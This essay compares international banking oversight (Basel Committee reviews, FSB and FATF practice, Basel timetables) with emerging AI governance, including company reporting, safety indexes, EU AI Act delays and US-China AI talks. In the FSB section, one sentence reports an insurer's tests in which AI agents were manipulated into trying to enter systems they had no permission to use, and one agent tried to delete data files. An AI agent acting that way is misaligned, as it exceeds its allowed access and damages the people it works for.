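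The team then estimates how much each remaining deviation changes the reported ratios of a sample of banks, which should normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. It also considers whether a deviation that is harmless now could become important within three years. A country cannot offset lenient rules in one area, such as derivatives, with stricter rules in another, such as mortgages.

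Next, the country sees the draft report and its preliminary grades, and it has until a cut-off date to amend its rules. A separate review team examines the draft, and the Committee meets to approve the final version by consensus. The country can comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. The Committee publishes the report together with the country's response.

| Grade | Effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition | Example |
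|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | Japan's capital rules, 2012 and 2016 |
| Largely compliant | Limited | US capital rules, 2014 |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant | EU capital rules, 2014 |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard | The EU's rules on counterparty credit risk, one component of its 2014 assessment |

The third grade was called "materially non-compliant" until October 2025, according to a note on the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022), the previous handbook.

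Assessors grade each component of a standard, and the overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade. For instance, the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* found two components materially non-compliant and graded the country one step higher overall.

After publication, a country does not have to change the rules in question, but it must tell the secretariat if it does, and it can ask for a better grade. Under the current handbook, however, a country that has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028 will be listed as non-compliant until it does. The United States could be one such country.

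Assessors do not check whether banks follow the rules or whether supervisors enforce them. Japan might well have passed such a review in the late 1990s.

### What members changed

The Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020) reports that reviews of capital rules found more than 1,200 deviations, most of which members corrected before the reviews were published. Reviews of a liquidity standard found over 200 more, and members corrected the vast majority. Indonesia amended its capital rules during 2016 and was graded largely compliant that December (Basel Committee, 2016).

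The cut-off date probably explains much of this. Preliminary findings are confidential, so a regulator can fix a mistake before that date and get credit for the fix in the published grade. The totals may also exaggerate the effect, because a missing definition and an exemption worth billions each count as one deviation.

By the end of the first round, 15 jurisdictions had compliant capital rules and three had largely compliant ones. The other nine were EU member states, which the Committee assessed together.

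Important members do not always get the top grade. The governor of the Bank of England chairs the FSB, but in December 2025 the Basel Committee graded the United Kingdom only largely compliant on both stable funding and large exposures, as Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reported.

### The European Union's grade

The Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant in December 2014. Its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) rated eight of the 14 components compliant and four largely compliant. The other two lowered the overall grade because EU law let banks hold too little capital against some loans to governments and companies, particularly smaller companies, and exempted certain derivatives from the charge for credit valuation adjustment.

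Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014) explains that legislators made these choices deliberately, to favour bank lending to governments and businesses. When a preliminary report found serious problems in 2012, Michel Barnier, the European commissioner responsible, reacted furiously. In 2014 the Commission was more constructive, but leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament attacked the Basel Committee as "working without legitimacy and without any transparency".

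Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, thought the grade would reduce the EU's influence. It quoted a senior policymaker as saying that "compliance is influence", meaning that a jurisdiction that applies the current standard faithfully has more say over the next one. According to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014), the rating agency Fitch argued that full compliance would help restore investors' confidence in risk-weighted assets but would require changes to the EU's capital regulation.

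The EU did not make all of those changes. While the EU was preparing its law for the last part of Basel III, the ECB (2022) urged legislators to follow the standard for the sake of financial stability and "the EU's international credibility". The legislators still kept the discount on capital for loans to small businesses, as the Bundesbank's *The EU banking package* notes. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* page lists no new review of the EU's capital rules since 2014, only the EU's own progress reports in 2016 and 2017. The EU's next grade for risk-weighted assets is due in the second quarter of 2029, according to the Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions*.

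Peer pressure corrected hundreds of technical deviations but not the ones that European politicians cared about. Only legislators could change the law, and they did not have to attend the meetings in Basel where officials felt the embarrassment. Still, the dispute concerned a limited part of the rules. An ECB paper on EU-specific choices estimates that most of the capital required of large banks comes directly from prescriptive Basel rules.

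### Reviews by the FSB and the Financial Action Task Force

FSB members agreed in 2010 to undergo an assessment by the IMF and the World Bank every five years, as well as peer reviews by other members. A country review typically checks whether the government has acted on the earlier assessment's recommendations. A thematic review compares all members on one subject. The FSB publishes both kinds, and most country reviews end in recommendations rather than an overall grade.

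The FSB has sometimes gone further. In 2011 it published the results of a review of about 60 jurisdictions, including many non-members. It named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative on sharing supervisory information, but neither had much international banking business to lose.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can do more damage to countries that fall short of its standards. Its assessors rate how well a country follows 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Since 2013 they have also rated whether the country's system works in practice, using 11 outcomes such as whether it prosecutes money launderers. This makes it harder for a country to comply only on paper. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively.

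The FATF can place a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The country agrees to an action plan and leaves the list after assessors visit and confirm the reforms. The FATF also keeps a much shorter "black list", which includes Iran and North Korea, and calls on other governments to take protective measures against the countries on it. It updates both lists three times a year.

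Many banks examine customers from grey-listed countries more closely or avoid them, though the list does not require banks to cut off a country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is grey-listed, or $3.8 billion for a $50 billion economy. The estimate is uncertain because listed countries often have other economic problems. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing, especially if they were closely tied to international banking.

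The FATF's grey list is less of a threat to large economies. FATF assessors rated the United States non-compliant in 2016 on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never put the country on the list. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

The more effective financial schemes share four features. Officials meet several times a year, so a government that ignores a finding soon has to face the people who made it. The standard is detailed enough to settle most arguments over what counts as a deviation. Outsiders can read the result. The government also has something to lose. The contrast between the EU and a grey-listed country suggests that financial losses influence politicians more reliably than damage to reputation does.

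### Company reports to the OECD

The closest AI equivalent to regular reporting covers companies rather than governments. In October 2023 the G7 countries published the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 voluntary actions, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents, for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a framework for these developers to report how they apply the code.

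The first 20 reports appeared that April. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part, as did Japanese groups such as NTT and SoftBank, several small firms and a preparatory school. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part.

The participants all answered the same questionnaire, which covers seven subjects, including risk evaluation, security and governance. Readers can therefore easily find what two companies wrote about the same subject. Judging which does better is much harder, because most answers are prose, and a company can describe its testing in general terms without giving results. A question about managing risk also means something different to a frontier developer than to a school that uses AI in its classes.

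The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them or grade the companies. The framework resembles the first part of the RCAP, in which members report their own progress, but lacks the second, in which others check it. A company that gives a vague answer faces no follow-up from a reviewer and no cut-off date. The framework may still be a useful record, because a journalist or a court can later compare a company's answer with what it did.

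### The AI Safety Index

Outside groups have tried to supply the missing grades. The best-known attempt is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to companies, and a panel of independent experts grades each company on six subjects, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing.

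| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | D− |

Most grades rose over the year, but the index used 42 indicators in the first edition, 33 in the second and 35 in the third, and the panel also changed. Zhipu's fall and recovery may therefore reflect changes in method as much as changes at the company. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers keeping control of AI more capable than people.

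An RCAP assessor compares a country's written rules with a standard the country has agreed to. The companies never agreed to the index's standard, and a company that dislikes its grade can point out that the publisher wants to restrict its business. The panel also has no right to see internal documents. The index is probably most useful to people who already have some influence over a company, such as employees or large customers, but lack the time to read eight safety frameworks.

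### Imitation and deadlines

Companies also watch one another. Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The three frameworks use similar ideas, particularly thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and staff who move between the companies probably helped spread them.

The Seoul commitments then set a deadline for companies to follow their peers. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in early February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 sets no such deadline, and the Geneva summit in June 2027 would be an obvious choice.

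Imitation can also weaken standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But if every developer had a similar clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Bank regulators had the same worry about lenient foreign rules in the 1980s and responded by agreeing on a minimum standard.

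### When criticism worked and when it did not

Public criticism has changed some company practices quickly. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within about a week the company said it would not take back anyone's shares and began releasing former employees from the promises. The documents made the practice hard to deny, ending it required little sacrifice, and OpenAI needed to keep the trust of its staff.

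Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation. About three weeks later, after complaints, it published a short report that gave critics part of what they wanted. By then, many people were already using the model.

OpenAI did not yield to criticism for releasing GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report. It said the model was not at the frontier and so did not need a report. OpenAI itself had decided what counted as a frontier model, so nobody could show that it had broken a rule.

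Criticism also had little effect at first in January 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of real people. xAI initially limited the feature to paying customers. It announced a broader block only after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. This is one case, and the outcry helped prompt regulators to act, but xAI made its biggest change once it risked losing markets.

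### What a first government review could assess

Members of the institute network compare how they test models, but governments do not yet have a scheme for grading each other's oversight of frontier developers.

A copy of the RCAP would not work yet for AI governance, because RCAP assessors compare domestic rules with an agreed text, and AI governance has no agreed limits. In a review closer to the FATF's effectiveness ratings, assessors could instead examine what a government is able to do and whether it has done it.

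| Question | Evidence reviewers could ask for |
|---|---|
| Can the government obtain a model before release? | Laws or agreements, and how many days testers had with each recent model |
| Are its tests sound? | Logs from a few evaluations, checked against the network's agreed principles |
| Does anyone verify that developers follow their own frameworks? | Audits, inspections or correspondence about missed commitments |
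| Does it learn about serious incidents? | The time between an incident and the developer's report |
| Can it act on a bad result? | Legal powers, and what happened the last time a test found a serious problem |

The second question would be the easiest to start with, because the members have already agreed on principles for evaluation. Reviewers from two or three other institutes could examine one test from each volunteering institute, give that institute a few months to correct its procedures, and then publish their findings with its response. Such a review would not require agreement on how dangerous a model may be.

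The later questions would be more sensitive. Test logs can contain methods for misusing a model, and developers would object to foreign officials reading their confidential documents. Reviewers could work under confidentiality agreements, as RCAP teams do, and publish only their conclusions. Governments without frontier developers could serve as reviewers, but they might hesitate to criticise a country whose models they want to use.

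The United States would be the most important country to review because its government oversees most of the leading developers, but it is perhaps the least willing, given its institute's new brief. A first round could go ahead without it, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU.

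## The time standards take and the speed of AI progress

A Basel Committee review of one country's rules takes about a year, and the standards have taken far longer to agree and adopt. Banking can tolerate some delay because it changes fairly slowly. The 8% minimum for total capital dates from 1988 and still applies. AI developers replace their best models within months, so a standard that took as long as a Basel agreement could arrive several generations after the models that prompted it.

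### The Basel timetable

Basel I went from a published draft to an agreement in seven months, while Basel II took almost six years to prepare, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*.

| | Proposal | Agreement | Planned start | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | December 1987 | July 1988 | End of 1992 | Members' large international banks met the minimum by September 1993 |
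| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 | End of 2006, or end of 2007 for the most advanced methods | 2007–2008 in Japan and the EU; later in the United States |
| Basel III | December 2009 | December 2010 | 2013, with a phase-in to 2019 | 2014 in the EU and for the largest American banks |
| 2017 package | Mostly 2014–2016 | December 2017; revised market-risk rules in January 2019 | January 2022, later moved to January 2023 | January 2025 for most of it in the EU; not yet in the United Kingdom or the United States |

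The seven months for Basel I are a little misleading, because members had worried about falling capital ratios since the early 1980s, and the United States and Britain had already worked out most of the design. The Committee agreed on Basel III quickly, 27 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, because few governments then wanted to be seen defending low levels of bank capital.

The 2017 package has lost most of its time since the agreement, at the national stage. This is the position in early December 2026:

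| Jurisdiction | Most of the package | Market-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New proposal in March 2026; final vote expected in December; no start date | Part of the same proposal |
| European Union | In force since January 2025 | Due in January 2027, with relief for banks until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Due in January 2027 | Due in January 2027, but January 2028 for banks' own models |

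The American proposal of 2023 differed substantially from the Basel text and would have raised capital requirements significantly. It failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The three federal banking agencies replaced it with a new proposal on 19 March 2026. EY's *US Basel III Proposal* notes that they gave no exact start date and asked for suggestions. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month. If the vote happens on time, the United States will have taken nine years to turn the agreement into a final rule, and its banks will still need time to prepare.

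### Where the time goes

A body that decides by consensus has to satisfy its most reluctant member. *International banking regulation* recounts that the Basel Committee published three drafts of Basel II, in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and postponed it repeatedly. In 2017 a dispute over the level of the output floor, mainly between American and European members, delayed the final Basel III package for most of the year.

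Impact studies also take time. The Committee asks banks to calculate how much capital they would need under a draft standard, then adjusts the draft if the results look wrong. One study of Basel II, in 2002–2003, involved more than 350 banks in over 40 countries. What these studies reveal can justify the delay. A later American study found that Basel II would have cut the participating banks' total minimum capital by about 15%, and the median bank's by roughly a quarter. American regulators had not expected such a large drop, and they delayed their own rule.

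Countries then transpose the standard into domestic law. The European Commission proposed its law for the 2017 package in October 2021, and most of it applied from January 2025. Part of this stage is ordinary legislative work, and part is waiting for other countries. A Council of the EU document and *PS1/26* (2026), the final policy statement from the PRA, the British bank regulator, both acknowledge this. Each regulator had a defensible reason to wait, but its delay also gave the others a reason to wait.

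Finally, capital standards take time to phase in. A bank that suddenly needs more capital may cut its lending, so the Committee gives banks several years to build capital up from profits. This reason applies only weakly to AI. A developer that has to run more tests can hire staff and buy computing power within months, though protecting model weights from a well-equipped foreign government could take much longer. An AI standard could probably have a much shorter phase-in than a capital standard, but it would likely still need consensus and domestic rule-making.

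### Counting in doublings

In November 2026 METR, the evaluator that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The number of doublings in a period is then:

*doublings = months ÷ 3.6*

| Period | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| FSB's AI practices, from draft to final version (June to October 2026) | 4 | 1 |
| Seoul commitments, from signing to the deadline for safety frameworks (May 2024 to February 2025) | 9 | 2.5 |
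| Institute network, from first joint test to first completed guidance (November 2024 to July 2026) | 20 | 5.6 |
| Basel I, from draft to planned start (December 1987 to December 1992) | 60 | 17 |
| 2017 package, from agreement to the revised planned start (December 2017 to January 2023) | 61 | 17 |
| 2017 package, from agreement to the British start (December 2017 to January 2027) | 109 | 30 |

This table illustrates scale and is not a forecast. Seventeen doublings would turn a one-hour task into one of about 130,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work, and nobody knows how to measure a model on a task that long. The result also depends heavily on the doubling rate. In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, based on models going back to 2019. At that rate, there would be fewer than nine doublings in the same 61 months, and task length would grow about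 400-fold. The faster recent rate also may not have applied throughout the Seoul period.

A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and evaluators still argue about what capability tests prove. But even two or three doublings cause problems for a rule that names a particular benchmark or lists particular abilities. The eight Seoul signatories that missed the nine-month deadline by ten months or more took long enough for at least another two or three doublings, even though they could write the document by themselves.

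Procedural rules, such as a duty to report a serious incident within days, should stay useful for longer. The Basel Committee's general principles for banking supervision have also lasted better than its formulas. It published 25 principles in 1997 and has revised them several times. The latest version, from 2024, has 29. They cover things like supervisors' powers and early intervention, which don't need recalculating when banks invent a new product.

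### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act sets dates for compliance but leaves the technical detail to slower standards bodies. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks decide whom to lend to. A company can show that it meets many of these requirements by following harmonised standards, which are detailed specifications from the European standards organisations. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, but the organisations, which work largely by consensus among national experts, missed it.

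The main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to comply without the specifications for doing so. An amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It moved those duties to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

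In November 2025, the Commission originally proposed that the duties start a set number of months after it confirmed that standards and other help were available, and no later than the two new dates. The final law is less flexible, but its fixed dates are easier to plan for. Companies that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 still had reason to regret it, and others may now doubt that the new dates will hold.

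Frontier developers, whose duties had already begun, did not get the same relief. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in just over nine months, finishing about two months after their own deadline. They consulted widely but did not need national standards bodies to agree on the text. The code may also have been quicker to write because it gives companies more freedom to choose their methods than a harmonised standard normally would.

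### How fast the FSB moved in 2026

The FSB's work on AI in 2026 suggests that a financial body can move quickly when it does not ask anyone to change the law.

In April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, the FSB was already collecting information from its members about the risk of autonomous cyberattacks and planning to share it with other regulators, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. FSB representatives discussed the model during the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Officials worried that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had so little access to the model. Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem, who leads the FSB's committee on emerging risks, said there was no immediate crisis but that officials had "work to do".

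On 10 June the FSB published a draft of 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gave the public six weeks to comment, less than half the 90 days the Basel Committee normally allows. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) quotes a statement that members had worked "on an accelerated timeframe". They could build on the FSB's assessments of AI in finance from 2017 and 2024.

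Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, then wrote to the G20 before its finance ministers and central bankers met on 31 August. He warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence in the whole financial system. He called on governments to support the safe and responsible release of models "as a priority" (FSB, 2026).

The final report came out on 15 October, a little over four months after the draft. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB had added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one case study, a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

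Four of the twelve practices deal with how a firm governs AI as a whole, for instance by making specific people accountable for it. The other eight concern individual uses, from checking data to human oversight. The FSB called the draft a "menu", and neither version is an international standard. Smaller firms and those with low-risk uses can apply fewer practices or adapt them. The practices set no minimum score that a regulator would have to write into law, so members had much less to disagree about than with the output floor.

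The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, asked that the FSB's practices and case studies not become prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). Because the text is non-binding, the FSB can update it as the technology changes, as it intends to do. But a firm that ignores an update breaks no FSB rule, so any objection would have to come from the firm's own supervisor.

The practices are also written for financial firms that use AI, not for the companies that develop it. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not design them for risks from frontier models, although some would help firms respond to those risks. The twelfth practice comes closest to reaching developers. It advises firms to manage their dependence on outside AI suppliers, which includes considering how transparent a supplier is and what would happen if its service stopped. A large bank could use this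 practice to demand more information from a developer, but only as a customer.

Bailey addressed his request for safer model releases to governments because the FSB cannot supervise a release itself. The FSB said it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", and AI stays on its agenda for 2027. At its members' November meeting, it concentrated on debt, a risk it knows well. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026) reports that the FSB warned about the rapid growth of debt to pay for AI investment, which borrowers might struggle to repay if AI companies' values or earnings disappointed.

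### What it would cost to go faster

Governments could speed up an AI standard by agreeing on lasting principles and putting the details that will soon be outdated in a technical annex. They might promise that every frontier model will undergo repeatable tests before release, and let the AI institutes revise the list of tests every six months. This would suit the institutes, which already write guidance on methods. But the annex can matter more than the principle. A government that agreed to "appropriate testing" may find two years later that the list includes a test it never agreed to and its main developer cannot pass.

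Governments can partly deal with this by openly delegating the updates and keeping a veto. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold for the riskiest models, and the European Parliament or the Council normally has three months to object. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further. If its parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can bring forward the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, without a new ratification. The United States seems unlikely to accept such terms for its AI developers.

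Delegation can also weaken a standard as quickly as it strengthens one. EU legislators gave the European Commission power to postpone or adjust the market-risk rules for banks. The Commission postponed them for the full two years allowed, then adopted three years of adjustments. These include a multiplier that offsets any rise in capital requirements for market risk until the end of 2029. AFME (2026), a lobby group for banks and other financial firms in Europe, welcomed the multiplier. If an AI body had similar freedom, developers would press it to delay or weaken its standards every time a rival country released a better model.

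Another approach is to make a rule start when models reach a certain capability, rather than on a set date. Basel III's countercyclical buffer works similarly. It lets authorities demand up to 2.5% more capital when lending grows dangerously fast, and authorities normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase. Developers would often get less notice from an AI trigger. If a rule began once models could complete 100-hour tasks and the best model had reached 25 hours, two more doublings would set it off. That would take about seven months at METR's recent rate, or 14 months at its earlier one, so a developer who knew the trigger could still only guess the date.

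Governments can agree on triggers more easily because they don't yet know whose company will reach one first. The argument would resume once a model came close, because the leading developer's home government would have a strong incentive to dispute the test result, and current tests make that easy.

Expiry dates would stop obsolete rules from lingering, because members would have to renew each rule or let it lapse. But in a body that works by consensus, a single member could end a rule by refusing to renew it. Legislatures also miss renewal deadlines. An American law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November.

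It would be safer to leave the old annex in force until members agree on a new one. Developers would have to run some outdated tests alongside better ones for a while, but no government could remove the standard by staying away from a meeting. The institute network, which has no rules to expire yet, could easily start by setting a fixed date for revising its July 2026 guidance.

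## Geopolitical rivalry and the limits of technical cooperation

The institute network can revise its guidance fairly easily because its members are mostly allies and treat the work as technical. Many accounts of the Basel Committee similarly attribute its success to bank supervisors keeping politics out of their work. China's record in the financial bodies suggests that this approach can also work between rivals. Applying it to AI is harder because governments see the technology itself as a source of power.

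### How technical framing keeps politics out

In political science, depoliticisation means handing a contested decision to experts or a fixed rule so that politicians appear to have little to do with it. The idea that this helps countries cooperate dates back at least to 1943, when David Mitrany argued in *A Working Peace System* that governments with deep political differences could still run practical services together, and that the habit of cooperating might spread.

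In banking, the method divided a dispute over whose banks should bear the cost of new rules into smaller questions, such as what risk weight to give a mortgage. An official could concede on a risk weight without any minister appearing to lose. The negotiations were still political. If Oatley and Nabors are right, the 1988 accord shifted income from Japanese to American banks, and the technical language made that harder to see.

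It helped that most of the Committee's founders were military allies of the United States, so a stronger Japanese bank was a commercial problem for Washington but did not threaten its security.

They also shared a fear of bank failure. On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day and never received the dollars they were due in New York. The central bank governors set up the Committee before the end of the year.

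Finally, few voters cared about bank capital. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business and its experts have the most influence over issues the public ignores. This suggests that public inattention made agreement easier but also helped the banks.

### China's record in the financial bodies

The first two conditions looked much weaker after 2009, when the Basel Committee and the FSB admitted China, Russia, India and other large emerging economies. China was not an ally of the founding members, and its government owned its largest banks. Based on Walter's work on East Asia, an observer could reasonably have expected mock compliance.

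China has a better formal compliance record than several of the Basel Committee's founding members. The Committee graded China's capital rules compliant in 2013. A year later, it gave the United States a lower grade and the European Union a much lower one. China also applied its version of the Committee's 2017 package from January 2024, a year before the EU and well before the United States.

China had its own reasons to comply:

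- **Expansion abroad:** Chinese banks wanted to grow in the United States, where the law requires comprehensive supervision at home. The Federal Reserve first accepted that a Chinese bank met this condition in 2012, when it let ICBC buy a small American bank.
- **Reform at home:** China had moved huge amounts of bad loans out of its largest banks around 2000. Regulators who wanted to prevent a repeat could use an international standard against local officials and bank managers who wanted easy credit.
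- **Status:** a country that had just gained a seat had reason to show that it deserved one. Peter Knaack, who studied China's adoption of the standards in 2017, called it "an unlikely champion of global finance".
- **Concessions:** the FSB's 2015 rules on how much loss the largest banks must be able to absorb gave banks from emerging economies six more years to comply. At the time, all the banks that qualified were Chinese.

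However, the grades measure written rules. Baoshang Bank, a regional lender in Inner Mongolia, reported few bad loans in its 2016 accounts, the last it published. Regulators took it over in 2019, and it later went bankrupt. China also got a failing grade in the FSB's 2026 review of public funding for failing banks.

Cooperation has continued through several years of tariffs, sanctions and export controls. In August 2024 the American and Chinese authorities exchanged letters naming the officials who should contact each other in a financial crisis. China has kept its seats in both bodies. Russia lost access to meetings after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so framing cooperation as technical does not protect it in every conflict, but the Committee kept working without Russia.

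### Rival forums for AI

China does not belong to the institute network. Several Chinese universities and research institutes launched a partial counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The association is a coalition rather than a single government agency, so it would be an awkward fit for the network even if the members wanted China to join.

The United States and China have each been building other groups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes most of those in the table. The newest is a November 2026 declaration by the United States and eight partners. It aims to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

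| Forum | Membership in 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU; China is outside | Methods for testing models |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Discussion; first session in July 2026, second due in May 2027 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Yearly reports on the evidence |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by July; China proposed it and would probably host it in Shanghai | Cooperation on AI development and innovation |
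| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
| Supply-chain declaration of November 2026 | The United States and eight partners | Protection from risks involving China |

Only the two UN bodies, the panel and the dialogue, are meant for all countries, and neither writes standards. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. This is a very cautious form of depoliticisation. The panel can keep rival countries reading the same report as long as it does not tell any of them what to do. The United States sent a White House adviser to the first dialogue, where the adviser's speech stressed AI adoption and economic growth.

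China's proposed organisation may appeal to governments more than a safety body would. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. China has also moved into model evaluation, the network's own subject. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools. If it attracts many members, two groups of countries could end up with different tests for the same risks.

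A country can still join both a Chinese-led organisation and an American-led one, and the EU belongs to both Pax Silica and the institute network. But neither China nor the United States has so far accepted a forum that the other runs.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have done more directly with each other. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round of talks followed in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

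When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to resume government talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol on best practices to stop "non-state actors" from obtaining the most powerful models. He also said the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead. Fudan University notes that by focusing on criminals and terrorists, Bessent gave the two governments a common threat other than each other.

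In September Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue, set up a channel for AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

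Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

The White House announced that the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), a notice of the same agreement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence.

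Bessent told a New York audience on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). These topics are close to the institutes' own work and would be the most promising subjects for a common standard.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that both leaders agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no joint commitment on military AI, but reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control.

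The same week showed the limits of cooperation just as clearly. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at the summit. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

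The two governments now have a dialogue, an unfinished warning channel and a principle about military decisions, but no common standard that a regulator could apply to a developer. They also mostly lack the three conditions that helped the Basel Committee. The two countries are military rivals, their presidents negotiate the subject in public, and the shared fear is only partly present.

### Why a rival's lead differs from a rival's bank failure

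If a large Chinese bank fails, American banks that have lent to it lose money. The United States therefore gains when China supervises its banks well, and a sound Chinese bank does not make America less safe. A Chinese AI developer that becomes both safer and more capable is less welcome to American officials, who see the capability itself as a threat. Bessent has called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance".

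In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco put this kind of worry into a formula:

*U = V − k × (W − V)*

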